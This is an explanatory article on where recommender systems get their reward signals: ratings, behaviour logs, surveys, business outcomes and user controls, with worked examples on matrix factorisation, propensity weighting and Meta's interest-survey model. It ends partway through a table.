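# Reward signals in recommender systems by source: ratings, behaviour, business metrics and diversity

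## Where a recommender's reward comes from

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large collection to show a particular person, such as the next song on a streaming service, the products on a shop's front page or the posts in a social feed. Elaine Rich built one of the earliest, Grundy, in 1979. It sorted readers into types by asking them questions, then suggested books to suit each type. Later systems relied on ratings. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix ran a public contest in which contestants used about 100 million film ratings of one to five stars to try to predict ratings that Netflix had held back.

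Most of the evidence now comes from behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) published a month of logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, in *KuaiRecV2*. Each entry records how many milliseconds of a video the user played and whether the user watched for long, liked the video, followed its creator, forwarded it, commented, searched, opened the creator's profile, or gave the negative response that the logs label "hate". No field measures the quality of the recommendation, so engineers combine the available fields into a *reward*, the number they train or tune the recommender to increase. The choice of fields matters because training increases the whole reward, including any part that has nothing to do with a good recommendation.

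### From catalogue to screen

Kuaishou has roughly a billion videos to choose from, too many for a careful model to examine in the time available. Large platforms split the work into stages because of this trade-off between quality and speed, according to *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025). *Retrieval* uses lightweight methods to cut the catalogue to between a few hundred and about a thousand candidates. *Ranking* scores each candidate with a heavier model, sometimes after a coarse pass that reduces the pool. *Re-ranking* adjusts the ordered list as a whole.

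The social network X has published the code of its main feed. The code retrieves posts from accounts the user follows and from everywhere else. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways. In one published version, according to the newsletter codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, the score is a weighted sum of eighteen such probabilities and one other metric. Four of the weights are negative, so a predicted block lowers the score. A rule that combines several predictions into one ranking score is called a *value formula*. The code then multiplies the score of each additional post by the same author by a progressively smaller factor, down to a minimum, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen.

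Retrieval and ranking models often estimate different quantities. A retrieval model commonly estimates P(i|u), the probability that user u will turn to item i next. A ranking model estimates P(y|i,u), the probability of response y once user u is shown item i. Li and colleagues note that either type of model can be used for retrieval or ranking. The difference still matters for the reward, because a model that only predicts the next click cannot distinguish a video the user clicks and enjoys from one the user clicks and hates.

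Some newer systems combine the stages into one model. *Gryphon-v2* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex, describes a model that replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and two ranking stages on Yandex Music and raised the number of active users by 1.41%. That model still has a separate part for ranking, and results from Kuaishou's OneRec suggest why. As *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) recounts, OneRec generates 512 candidates per request. Time spent in the app matched the older pipeline (+0.01%) when the app showed the model's own top choices and rose by 0.54% when a reward model selected among the candidates, so nearly all of the gain came from applying the reward.

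### What "reward" means in training

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known outcomes, such as whether a user clicked on an item they were shown. The model only predicts responses, and the click data doesn't include how much a click is worth. Engineers add the reward either through the value formula, which sets the worth of each predicted response, or through training, by giving some examples more weight than others.

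Netflix has taken the training route. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a ranker built on a large language model whose training minimises, in simplified form,

$$L=\sum_j w_j\,\ell_j$$

where ℓ<sub>j</sub> is the model's error on example j and w<sub>j</sub> is a weight that separate reward models assign to it. An example with a weight of 3 pulls on the model three times as hard as one with a weight of 1. Viewing that tends to precede a return to the service, or a wider exploration of the catalogue, gets a larger weight. Other weights shift the balance between films, games, live events and podcasts to suit business aims. The team also tried reinforcement learning, which gave additional gains in early experiments, but put it off because of the training cost.

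Reinforcement learning dispenses with the known answers. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, set recommendation out as a loop. The *state* is the user's history so far and the *action* is the item to show. The user responds, the system converts the response into a number R, and the longer history becomes the next state. Training looks for a rule of choice that makes the discounted total as large as possible:

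$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0, only the next response matters. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third of its value. An item that brings no immediate reward can therefore get credit for the rewards that follow it. A supervised ranker can do this only indirectly, through weights like Netflix's.

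The number R may come directly from an event or from a model's estimate. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) introduces a reward based on playing time itself, whereas the previous version relied on a learned reward model alone. One argument in the report is that real feedback avoids *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. That seems right about one kind of hacking, because without a reward model there are no model mistakes to exploit. But playing time is itself a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly, and a recommender can raise it without pleasing anyone. The underlying difficulty, as *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) explains, is that satisfaction is a hidden variable, which engineers observe only through sparse and noisy behaviour over days or weeks.

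### Four sources

*User statements*, or explicit feedback, are judgements that a person gives deliberately, such as a star rating, a tap on "not interested" or a survey answer. *User behaviour*, or implicit feedback, is what a person does while using the service, such as clicking, skipping or spending time on an item (dwell time, or watch time for video). *Business outcomes* include revenue, conversions (commercially valued actions such as a purchase or subscription) and retention (whether and how often people come back). *Operator objectives* are properties that the operator wants the recommendation list to have regardless of what a given user does, above all diversity.

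Records of user behaviour yield far more data than surveys. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Entire Space Multi-Task Model*, counted clicks and purchases over 8.95 billion *impressions* (an impression is one showing of one item to one user) at Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025), in *Yambda-5B*, released 4.65 billion listens from Yandex Music, along with likes and dislikes. On the video platform in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), a questionnaire appeared on about 0.5% of views, and users clicked on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires.

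| Source | Example | Who produces it | How soon it arrives | Share of impressions that carry it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User statements | Survey answer, dislike | The user, on purpose | Usually within moments, if at all | Survey answers: under 0.01% of views (video platform). Dislikes: about 0.25 per 100 listens (Yandex Music) |
| User behaviour | Click, watch time | The user, in passing | Seconds to minutes | Clicks: 3.6% (Taobao). Watch time: every video that starts in an autoplay feed |
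| Business outcomes | Purchase, return visit | The user's action, as the business records it | Minutes to weeks | Purchases: 0.02% (Taobao). Return visits: none directly |
| Operator objectives | Variety of a list | The operator, by calculation | At once, even before the user sees the list | Every list |

A return visit is tied to a user rather than to a particular impression, so someone has to decide which of the hundreds of items that user saw last week should get the credit. Variety is likewise a property of a whole list, not of any single item. For the other signals in the table, platforms have the most data on those that mean least by themselves, such as a few seconds of play, and the least data on what users have put into words.

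The main source of reward depends on the business. Zou and Sun distinguish transaction-oriented systems, such as shops, which aim for purchases and sales value, from content-oriented ones, such as video and news, which aim for clicks, time spent and satisfaction. Many rewards combine sources. The reward in *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) is a weighted sum of the gains over a baseline in short-term engagement, revenue and a short-term proxy for retention. The company's strategy determines the weights.

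### Other ways to sort the same signals

Signals from the same source can mean different things, and other researchers group signals by properties other than source. *VK-LSVD* (2026), a dataset from the Russian social network VK, lists "viral" signals such as shares separately from deeper engagement such as opening the comments.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) replaces boxes with four scales:

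- *Impulsive to deliberative* concerns the user's state of mind. Resharing a link without opening it sits at the impulsive end, filling out a survey at the other.
- *Effortless to onerous* concerns the work involved, from a click to a long written comment.
- *Inferred to stated* concerns how the platform learns of a preference: it infers one from dwell time, while the user states one by changing a setting.
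- *Ambiguous to clear* concerns how confidently anyone can interpret the signal. People comment on things they love and on things they loathe, so a bare count of comments is ambiguous.

The third scale corresponds to an old distinction in economics between *stated preference*, which is what people say they want, and *revealed preference*, which is what their choices suggest they want. The two can differ. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, cite a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that posts close to the limit of what Facebook allowed drew more engagement, even from people who said afterwards that they disliked them. Neither kind of preference is the same as *user welfare*, which is how well off the person actually is. Recommenders add a further problem, because choices reveal preferences only among the options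 on offer, and the recommender selects those options.

Cunningham and colleagues wrote their paper after a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms, and they group metrics by how those platforms use them. The last column of the table below adds the nearest match among the four sources.

| Metric type | What it measures | Example | Nearest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The active choice to use the platform | Daily active users | Business outcomes |
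| Engagement | An action on an item | Click, like, watch time | User behaviour |
| Quality metric | A merit or fault of an item, whoever views it | Toxicity score | Operator objectives |
| Item-level survey | An answer about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" | User statements |
| User-level survey | An answer about the platform or the user's general attitudes | A rating of today's experience | User statements |
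| User control | A setting that changes what appears later | "See less like this", block | User statements |

"Platforms maximize X" can refer to any of four levels of objective. A *topline objective* is a goal for a team or the whole company, such as revenue or daily users. A *holdback objective* is a team's goal over six to twelve months, measured against a group of users who never received the new features. A *launch objective* guides the decision to release a change after an experiment of a week or two. A *value function objective* is a prediction inside the ranking formula, such as the estimated probability of a click. A change can do badly at one level and well at another. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's. A two-week launch test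 on watch time would probably have led YouTube to reject the change.

### Signals that fit two boxes

A like is a deliberate judgement, which makes it a user statement. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless count it as engagement because, unlike a control, it doesn't directly change the feed and other people can see it. A user may like something partly to please a friend. Likes are also vague, because someone who likes a photograph of a celebrity at the Grammys may care about the awards, the artist or the dress. Their advantage is that they are numerous. There are about 1.9 likes per 100 listens on Yandex Music, and likes make up 4.78% of interactions in the Chinese short-video data of *Inverse Learning with Extremely Sparse Feedback for Recommendation* (2023), where "hate" accounts for 0.08%.

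Purchases are harder to classify. Lin and colleagues class them with ratings as explicit feedback. The Knight-Georgetown Institute treats them as stated preferences but also as ambiguous, since people buy on impulse. A purchase is also income for the shop, so a reward can count conversions or sales value, neither of which includes the customer's opinion of the purchase. Counting conversions gives a phone cable and a laptop one point each, while counting sales value may favour the laptop a hundredfold.

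The institute lists long watch time as "deliberative" and watch time as "ambiguous". These labels are compatible because the first describes the viewer's state of mind and the second describes what an analyst can conclude from the number. A person can watch a video with full attention for twenty minutes and still regret it. Which signal is useful also depends on the screen layout. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, explain that Kuaishou has one layout with two columns of thumbnails, where a click is a critical sign of interest, and another where videos play automatically and there is nothing to click, so viewing time has to be used instead.

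### Reliability, validity and bias

Every source can be judged on its reliability, validity and bias. A source is *reliable* if the same user, in the same state, would give the same reading again. It is *valid* if the reading measures what the engineers intended. It is *biased* if its readings err consistently in one direction, or err more for some users and items than for others.

The Yandex Music data give a rough indication of how reliable likes are, because they record withdrawn likes. Ploshkin and colleagues count 32.9 million "unlikes" against 89.3 million likes, or about 37 for every 100. This ratio is not an error rate, because tastes change and some of the withdrawals must cancel likes from before the eleven months of data. Only 5% of the unlikes followed a recommendation, compared with 42% of the likes, which looks more like people tidying their libraries than correcting mistakes.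 Even so, the withdrawals show that a recorded like is not always final. Random error of this sort shrinks when engineers average over many users.

More data does not make a measure more valid. An app can log watch time to the millisecond, with almost perfect reliability, and still be measuring the wrong thing. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) points to video length as one cause, since twenty seconds of watch time can mean that a user finished a short clip or gave up early on a long one.

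Logs are often biased before the user does anything, because they contain responses only to what an earlier recommender showed. To get around this, Gao and colleagues built the KuaiRand dataset by having Kuaishou insert randomly chosen videos into ordinary feeds for about two weeks without telling users, and collected 1,186,059 responses from 27,285 people. Bias also depends on who responds. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that only about 29% of users in KuaiRand had given negative feedback on at least one video during the collection period, so a reward built on that feedback reflects the tastes of a minority. Surveys can have the same problem, even though platforms typically show them to a random sample of users. Where fewer than 2% of the people who see a questionnaire click on it, the respondents are largely self-selected.

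## Ratings, likes and user controls

A star rating is the closest signal to a ready-made reward, because the user has already scored the item. But almost all ratings are missing. Someone who has rated 200 films has left tens of thousands unrated, so a recommender that ranks by ratings must first predict the missing ones.

### From stars to a ranking

The classical method is *matrix factorisation*. Imagine a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, nearly all of it blank. The model fills the cell for user u and item i with

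$$\hat y_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + v_u \cdot q_i$$

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The user bias b<sub>u</sub> is how far this user's ratings tend to lie above or below that average, and the item bias b<sub>i</sub> is the same measure for the item's ratings. The last term compares two short lists of numbers, one for the user's tastes and one for the item's character, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, used lists of 30 numbers on MovieLens, a film site run by the University of Minnesota. Training sets these numbers to whatever values predict the ratings best. Nobody chooses what each number stands for, but one may end up separating people who like horror from people who like romance.

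Suppose the average rating is 3.5, the user tends to rate 0.3 above it, the film tends to get 0.4 more than others, and the match between the two lists adds 0.5. The prediction is 4.7. Training looks for the values that minimise

$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}} (y_{ui}-\hat y_{ui})^2 + \lambda\left(b_u^2+b_i^2+\lVert v_u\rVert^2+\lVert q_i\rVert^2\right)$$

where y<sub>ui</sub> is the rating that the user really gave. The part multiplied by λ penalises large values, so that a user with only two ratings doesn't end up with an extreme profile. If the user in the example gives the film a 4, the error is −0.7. With a step size of 0.01, and leaving the penalty aside, training lowers both biases by 0.007, nudges the two lists in the same spirit, and moves on to the next rating.

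The recommender then sorts the films by predicted rating. For any one user, μ and b<sub>u</sub> are the same for every film, so they don't affect the order. They matter in training, where they keep the model from treating a generous rater's fours as enthusiasm. In the squared error, a mistake about a film at the bottom of the list counts as much as an equal mistake about one at the top, although the user sees only the top few.

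### Noise and anchoring

Using ratings as a reward signal assumes that they accurately measure the user's taste. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) tested this assumption in *I Like It... I Like It Not* by asking 118 people to rate the same 100 films on three occasions. They compared each person's earlier and later ratings using the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference. The RMSE was between 0.557 and 0.816 stars, depending on the conditions of the comparison.

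That limits how accurately any model can predict ratings. If each rating is a stable opinion plus independent noise, the difference between two ratings includes the noise from both. A perfect model of the stable opinion would therefore still be off by the measured figure divided by √2, or 0.39 to 0.58 stars. The rating model that Zhao and colleagues ran had an RMSE of 0.957 on ratings it hadn't seen. The comparison is rough because the two groups of people and the rating scales differed, but it suggests that roughly 17% to 36% of that model's squared error was noise that no model could have removed.

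People often rate the same item differently when asked again. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated film trailers several times. Only 35% gave the same rating every time, about half gave two different ratings, and 15% gave three or more. According to the paper, repeating the measurement can reverse the ranking of two recommenders, so a small advantage in rating error may mean very little.

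Averaging ratings reduces this kind of noise, but not the effect of anchoring. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) varied what people saw when they gave ratings, including the rating scale and the system's own prediction. The scale made little difference, but people rated towards the displayed prediction whether or not it was accurate. Even so, they could tell when a system was manipulating its predictions.

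Ratings that drift toward the displayed prediction are a particular problem when they serve as a reward. If a user whose own opinion is 3 sees a prediction of 4 and enters 3.25, the measured error falls from 1 to 0.75 although the model has not improved. The next round of training then uses a rating influenced by the model's own prediction. Anyone who can raise a prediction can also raise later ratings, which makes coordinated rating more attractive.

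### From stars to thumbs

Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs up or down in 2017. Todd Yellin, then its vice-president of product, told reporters that thumbs had brought in 200% more ratings than stars in a test. He also said that members would give a serious documentary five stars and a broad comedy three, but watch far more of the comedy. Years earlier, according to Zhao and colleagues, Netflix engineers Amatriain and Basilico had similarly argued that ranking by predicted rating alone can leave out things a member would want to watch but wouldn't rate highly.

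A thumb up or down carries at most 1 bit of information, compared with about 2.3 bits for a five-star rating. But Netflix received 200% more ratings with thumbs than with stars, which means three thumbs for every star rating, or up to 3 bits. By this rough measure, the switch increased the information collected, although thumbs could no longer distinguish a decent film from a favourite. Netflix partly restored that distinction in 2022 by adding a double thumb up.

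The model needs only a small change to handle thumbs and likes. A logistic function converts the same sum of biases and matches into a probability between 0 and 1, and training penalises confident wrong guesses instead of squared differences in stars. If a service offers only a like button, a missing like is hard to interpret, because the user may dislike the item, be indifferent to it or never press buttons.

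### Correcting for who rates

People mostly rate films they chose to watch, and they mostly choose films they expect to enjoy. Ratings are therefore *missing not at random*, meaning that the chance a rating exists depends on what it would be. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applies a correction from medical statistics, where researchers face the same problem when patients who received a drug differ from those who didn't.

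Take a film and 100 people, of whom 20 are fans.

| Group | People | Rating each would give | Chance of responding | Expected responses | Weight per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Others | 80 | 2 | 0.1 | 8 | 10 |

The 18 responses average (10 × 5 + 8 × 2) / 18 = 3.67, while the true mean is (20 × 5 + 80 × 2) / 100 = 2.6. The responses therefore overstate the film's rating by more than a star. Collecting more ratings in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

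The chance of observing a rating is its *propensity*. *Propensity weighting* multiplies each response by the inverse of its propensity, so a fan's response counts for two people and anyone else's for ten. The weighted total is 10 × 5 × 2 + 8 × 2 × 10 = 260, and dividing by the 100 people recovers the average of 2.6.

The general argument takes one line. Let δ<sub>j</sub> be the quantity to average over all N user-item pairs, let O<sub>j</sub> be 1 if pair j has a rating and 0 if not, and let p<sub>j</sub> be the propensity, so that the expected value of O<sub>j</sub> is p<sub>j</sub>. Then

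$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1N\sum_j \frac{O_j\,\delta_j}{p_j}\right]=\frac1N\sum_j \frac{p_j\,\delta_j}{p_j}=\frac1N\sum_j\delta_j$$

In the example, δ<sub>j</sub> is the rating itself. In training, δ<sub>j</sub> is the model's squared error, so the only change to matrix factorisation is to divide each squared error by that rating's propensity.

The uncorrected average can rank predictors in the wrong order. Schnabel and colleagues built a version of the MovieLens data in which they knew every rating, then hid about 95% of the ratings in a realistic pattern. They tested two deliberately flawed predictors. The first predicted five stars for a batch of one-star films, and the second made the much milder mistake of predicting five stars for the same number of four-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but the errors calculated from the visible ratings alone were 0.011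 and 0.173. The worse predictor appeared about fifteen times better because one-star ratings were so rare in the visible data that its mistakes hardly showed. Propensity weighting recovered the true figures almost exactly.

Outside a simulation, someone has to find the propensities. A platform that picks items at random, with probabilities it sets itself, knows them. Where users pick for themselves, engineers can work backwards from a small random sample using Bayes' rule:

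$$P(\text{rated}\mid \text{rating}=r)=\frac{P(\text{rating}=r\mid \text{rated})\,P(\text{rated})}{P(\text{rating}=r)}$$

In the example, fives make up 10 of the 18 responses, 18% of people respond, and a random sample would show that 20% of people would give a five. The estimated propensity for fans is (10/18 × 0.18) / 0.2 = 0.5, which is correct. A second method needs no such sample. It predicts who rates what from recorded facts, such as age or whether the shop promoted the item, and it fails to the extent that something unrecorded, such as a friend's tip, affects both the choice and the rating. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) is part of later work on those hidden causes.

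Schnabel and colleagues tried both methods on real ratings. Yahoo had more than 300,000 ratings of songs that users had chosen, plus ratings from 5,400 users who each rated ten songs that Yahoo had picked at random. The researchers used 5% of the random ratings to estimate propensities and the rest as the test, and weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. The second dataset came from 290 online workers who each browsed a mock shop of 300 coats, then rated 24 they had looked at and 16 random ones. For this dataset, the researchers estimated propensities from recorded facts alone, and weighting cut the error from 1.202 to 1.093. The datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in improvement to the method, but collecting a few random ratings seems worthwhile.

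The correction makes the estimate less stable. Each response from the larger group in the film example counts for ten people, and chance alone could easily make the number of those responses 5 or 11 instead of 8. The estimate would then be 2.0 or 3.2. Wrong propensities also cause errors. If the engineers think the larger group responds at a rate of 0.2, the estimate drops to 1.8. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 100 reduces the error and gives 3.0, which is still closer to the truth than 3.67. Weighting cannot correct for a propensity of zero, because people who never respond leave no ratings to weight.

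### Ratings against actions

Even if ratings were as clean as possible, a recommender trained on them might not serve people better than one trained on their behaviour. In a 2017 field experiment on MovieLens, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 1,508 volunteers to one of six recommenders, which they used for at least a month. Two were matrix factorisation models that differed only in their target. One predicted ratings, and the other predicted the probability of a "positive action", which meant opening a film's details, adding it to a wishlist or rating it 4 or higher. A third recommender learned from users' reactions how to blend the two predictions.

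| Measure over one month | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1* | 14.1* |
| Further pages browsed per user | 41.8 | 72.6* | 48.4 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7%* | 13.3%* |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2%* | 4.9%* |
| Further pages with a negative action | 17.5% | 33.0%* | 30.8%* |
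| Satisfaction in a survey | 2.89 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

The asterisks mark significant differences from the first column. Negative actions were ratings of 3.5 or lower and clicks on "not interested".

Training on actions doubled positive actions on the front page, as intended, but negative ones increased 2.6-fold. People also browsed many more pages. Survey respondents who browsed more tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they were still looking for something to watch. The blend kept most of the extra positive actions without a significant rise in browsing. Neither satisfaction nor the number of visits differed significantly between any of the three approaches.

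With only about 60 survey answers per question for each recommender, a modest difference in satisfaction could easily have gone unnoticed. The targets are also less distinct than their names suggest, because a high rating counted as a positive action. Still, a team that looked only at page views and positive actions would have declared a clear winner, which the users' own answers do little to support.

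### Hide, report and "not interested"

Some user controls train the recommender. On Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *User Control*, tapping "interested" or "not interested" feeds into the recommendation systems, and hiding a post with the X in its corner trains them to show fewer posts like it. Other controls, such as blocking an account, are filters and need no prediction.

Few people use any of these controls. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up, most platforms reported that at most a few percent of users did, leaving aside the follow button. One platform had raised participation as much as tenfold with prompts and more visible buttons. Default settings also have a large effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when Meta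 hid them by default. Users' preferences can hardly have changed fifty-fold, so an untouched setting is poor evidence that the user is content with it.

Use of controls is not always low. *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* found that 25% of users on a film recommendation site tried switching between recommenders. Most of them switched a few times and then settled on one. People who visit a site for film recommendations may care more about this control than people scrolling a social feed.

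Sparse controls can still improve the feed for people who never use them, because a model can learn from the few who do and predict for everyone. Facebook trained a model to estimate p(dislike), the probability that a user would give negative feedback such as tapping the X, and added the estimate to its ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report the results from internal documents of 2022. Users' survey ratings of posts rose by 3.3% for being worth their time, 3.9% for helping them understand political issues, and 4.3% for leading to useful political discussions. "Viral inflammatory content" became 8–10% less common. This is better evidence than most in this area, because Facebook trained the model on one signal and judged it by another. However, the dislikes come from a self-selected few, so propensity weighting would apply to them as much as to film ratings.

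Users have little reason to give false feedback through a control that affects only their own feed, but they have more reason when a report or block counts against a post in other people's feeds. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported posts and accounts to help themselves, their own account or a cause. Platforms have responded by capping how much such signals can count, and some have explored scoring how trustworthy each user's reports are. That score can determine whether a report lowers a post's rank immediately or sends it to a human reviewer. LinkedIn uses reports to order its reviewers' queue, so a false report there wastes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't by itself lower the post's rank.

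### Requests in the user's own words

Users can't express a request like "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" with a button. Language models have made it practical to accept such requests in writing, and several of Meta's apps now do. Threads introduced Dear Algo in February 2026. According to Meta (2026), a user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, and their feed changes for three days. Other users can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Instagram has a more conventional control, a list of topics inferred from the user's activity, which the user can edit. According to Social Media Today, Instagram first tested the list on short videos in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026, and later added it to the main feed.

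Facebook followed on October 13, 2026. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can add or remove topics, or describe what they want to a chatbot, in both the main feed and short videos. Someone who taps "not interested" may also be asked what they disliked. The answer could make the signal much less ambiguous, because a tap alone doesn't reveal whether the person disliked the subject, the source or the tone. It is unclear whether many people will bother. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues described had foreseen assistants of this kind, but doubted that users who ignore simple buttons would write full sentences.

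A user who asks in writing for fewer disaster videos can cancel that request by watching them. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that Meta combines written instructions with its existing signals. If, for example, the request lowered the ranking score of disaster videos by 0.3 and each one the user finished raised it by 0.05, six finished videos would cancel the request without any notice to the user. Users can only watch videos that the feed still shows, so a weak response to the request leads to the viewing that later outweighs it.

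One argument for letting behaviour count is that people forget what they asked for, their tastes change, and the language model may have misread their request. Threads handles the first two problems with a three-day limit, which is crude but set in advance, so users know when the request ends. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, starts from the opposite failure, in which a person spends two weeks reading about a friend's suspected illness, gets good news, and keeps seeing the illness in the feed. Trattner would therefore let a soft "show less" adapt to behaviour but keep an explicit pause or removal in force for its stated duration, unless the user changes it.

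That seems the better rule, and outsiders can test it. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic comes back before the agreed date, and whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency against a suitable baseline. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors already take a similar approach, recommending that feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when it assesses whether platforms comply with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

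## Survey answers as a reward

In an *item-level survey*, the platform asks a user about a randomly chosen impression, whereas dislikes and reports come only from people who decide to press a button. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues already used such surveys.

Survey answers are too rare to use directly for ranking, so platforms train a model on them and rank by its predictions. YouTube has said its model predicts "potential survey responses for everyone".

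### From a question to a score

Platforms have to decide which impressions can trigger the survey question. Meta's survey, described in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), appeared at random throughout a video feed, whether the user had watched the video or skipped it. Kuaishou's questionnaire appears only after seven seconds of viewing or half of the video. Waiting makes it more likely that people have seen enough to judge, but it leaves out the videos they rejected at once. The model then has no survey answers for the videos it should most avoid recommending and has to infer them from other videos.

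The people who answer surveys are still largely self-selected. To correct for this at TikTok, *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict who will answer and uses its predictions for propensity weighting. One of the second model's most useful inputs is the number of surveys the person has answered before.

They judged the result by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For TikTok's satisfaction survey, weighting raised the AUC from 0.742 to 0.766. In the quarter of cases where users were least likely to answer, it rose from 0.71 to 0.855, though some of that increase may be random variation because this group supplies the fewest answers.

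Training raises another difficulty. If one network learns from behaviour and survey answers together, examples of behaviour outnumber answers by thousands to one, and the network adapts almost entirely to behaviour. The solution in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* is to give the answers their own small set of parameters, which errors in predicting behaviour cannot change. Training minimises

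$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{survey}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{align}}$$

The first term covers behaviour and the second covers survey answers. The third pushes the main model to score a video that satisfied people above one that didn't, and the two λ's set how much the survey terms count. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, "dissatisfied" ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and a seven-day retention measure rose by about 0.04% in both. Watch time also rose by about half a per cent, so survey answers improved without a loss of engagement in this test.

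Pinterest partly avoids the scarcity of survey answers by asking many people about the same images. Kapil, Giemza and colleagues describe a survey that collected at least ten user ratings of how visually pleasing each of 5,000 images was. The company averaged each image's ratings, which cuts random error by a factor of about three (the square root of ten). It then trained a small network to predict which of two images on the same broad subject had the higher average. The 5,000 images yield about 2.5 million such pairs, but these reuse the same ratings and add no new opinions.

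Averaging answers across people suits a quality that they broadly agree on. Kapil and colleagues argue that it wouldn't work for personal relevance, which differs from person to person. A question about someone's own interests gets only one answer per person and item, so averaging can't reduce the noise.

### Meta's interest survey

Meta described a complete personalised survey system in January 2026. Its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model helps rank videos on Facebook Reels. Every day, Meta asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse. It also converts each answer to yes or no, which simplifies the model and removes some of the variation in how people use a five-point scale, but makes some neighbouring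 grades count as the same answer.

Facebook's main ranking model predicts many responses to each video. UTIS is a thin layer that takes those predictions as inputs, along with some features of the user's behaviour and the video's content. For example, if the main model predicts a long watch but almost no chance of a like or a follow, and earlier videos with similar predictions got poor survey answers, UTIS gives the video a low score.

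A small layer like this can learn from thousands of answers, whereas a full ranking model would need vastly more. But it also misses what the main model misses, so two videos with the same predictions and features get the same score, even if the user would have answered differently about each. The survey answers therefore largely determine how much each predicted behaviour counts, and add less new information about the videos than the name of the system suggests.

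Meta compared the model with the rule of thumb it had used before to identify a user's interests.

| Measure | What it means | Earlier rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | Share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Share of real matches that were found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures also reveal how many videos people considered a match. If s is that share, P the precision and R the recall, the share of videos classified wrongly is

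$$1-\text{accuracy} = s\left(1-2R+\frac{R}{P}\right)$$

Both columns give s ≈ 0.39, so about 393 of every 1,000 answers were matches. Meta's earlier rule picked out about 369 videos and was right about 178 of them, while UTIS picks out about 411 and is right about 260. This is a real improvement, but the earlier rule was a very weak baseline. A rule that never predicted a match would have been 61% accurate, slightly better than the earlier rule.

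Facebook uses the score in both final ranking and retrieval. In final ranking, it is one input to the value formula, where it gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. In retrieval, it helps rebuild each user's profile of interests, and Meta also trains retrieval models to imitate the predicted scores. Using it in retrieval matters because a better final score cannot help a niche video that was never retrieved.

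In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%, which mainly confirms that ranking by predicted survey answers improves those answers. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says every use of the model improved its most important retention metric, but gives no figure.

### Asking people whether they will return

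Bakhshi and colleagues compared how well answers to three survey questions helped predict whether a person would come back to watch videos the next day. They put the questions to separate groups of users in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. Their baseline model used 28 days of the person's history, same-day activity, reactions to the video, and facts such as age group. They then added each survey's answers separately.

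| Survey | Question | Answers | Accuracy of next-day prediction |
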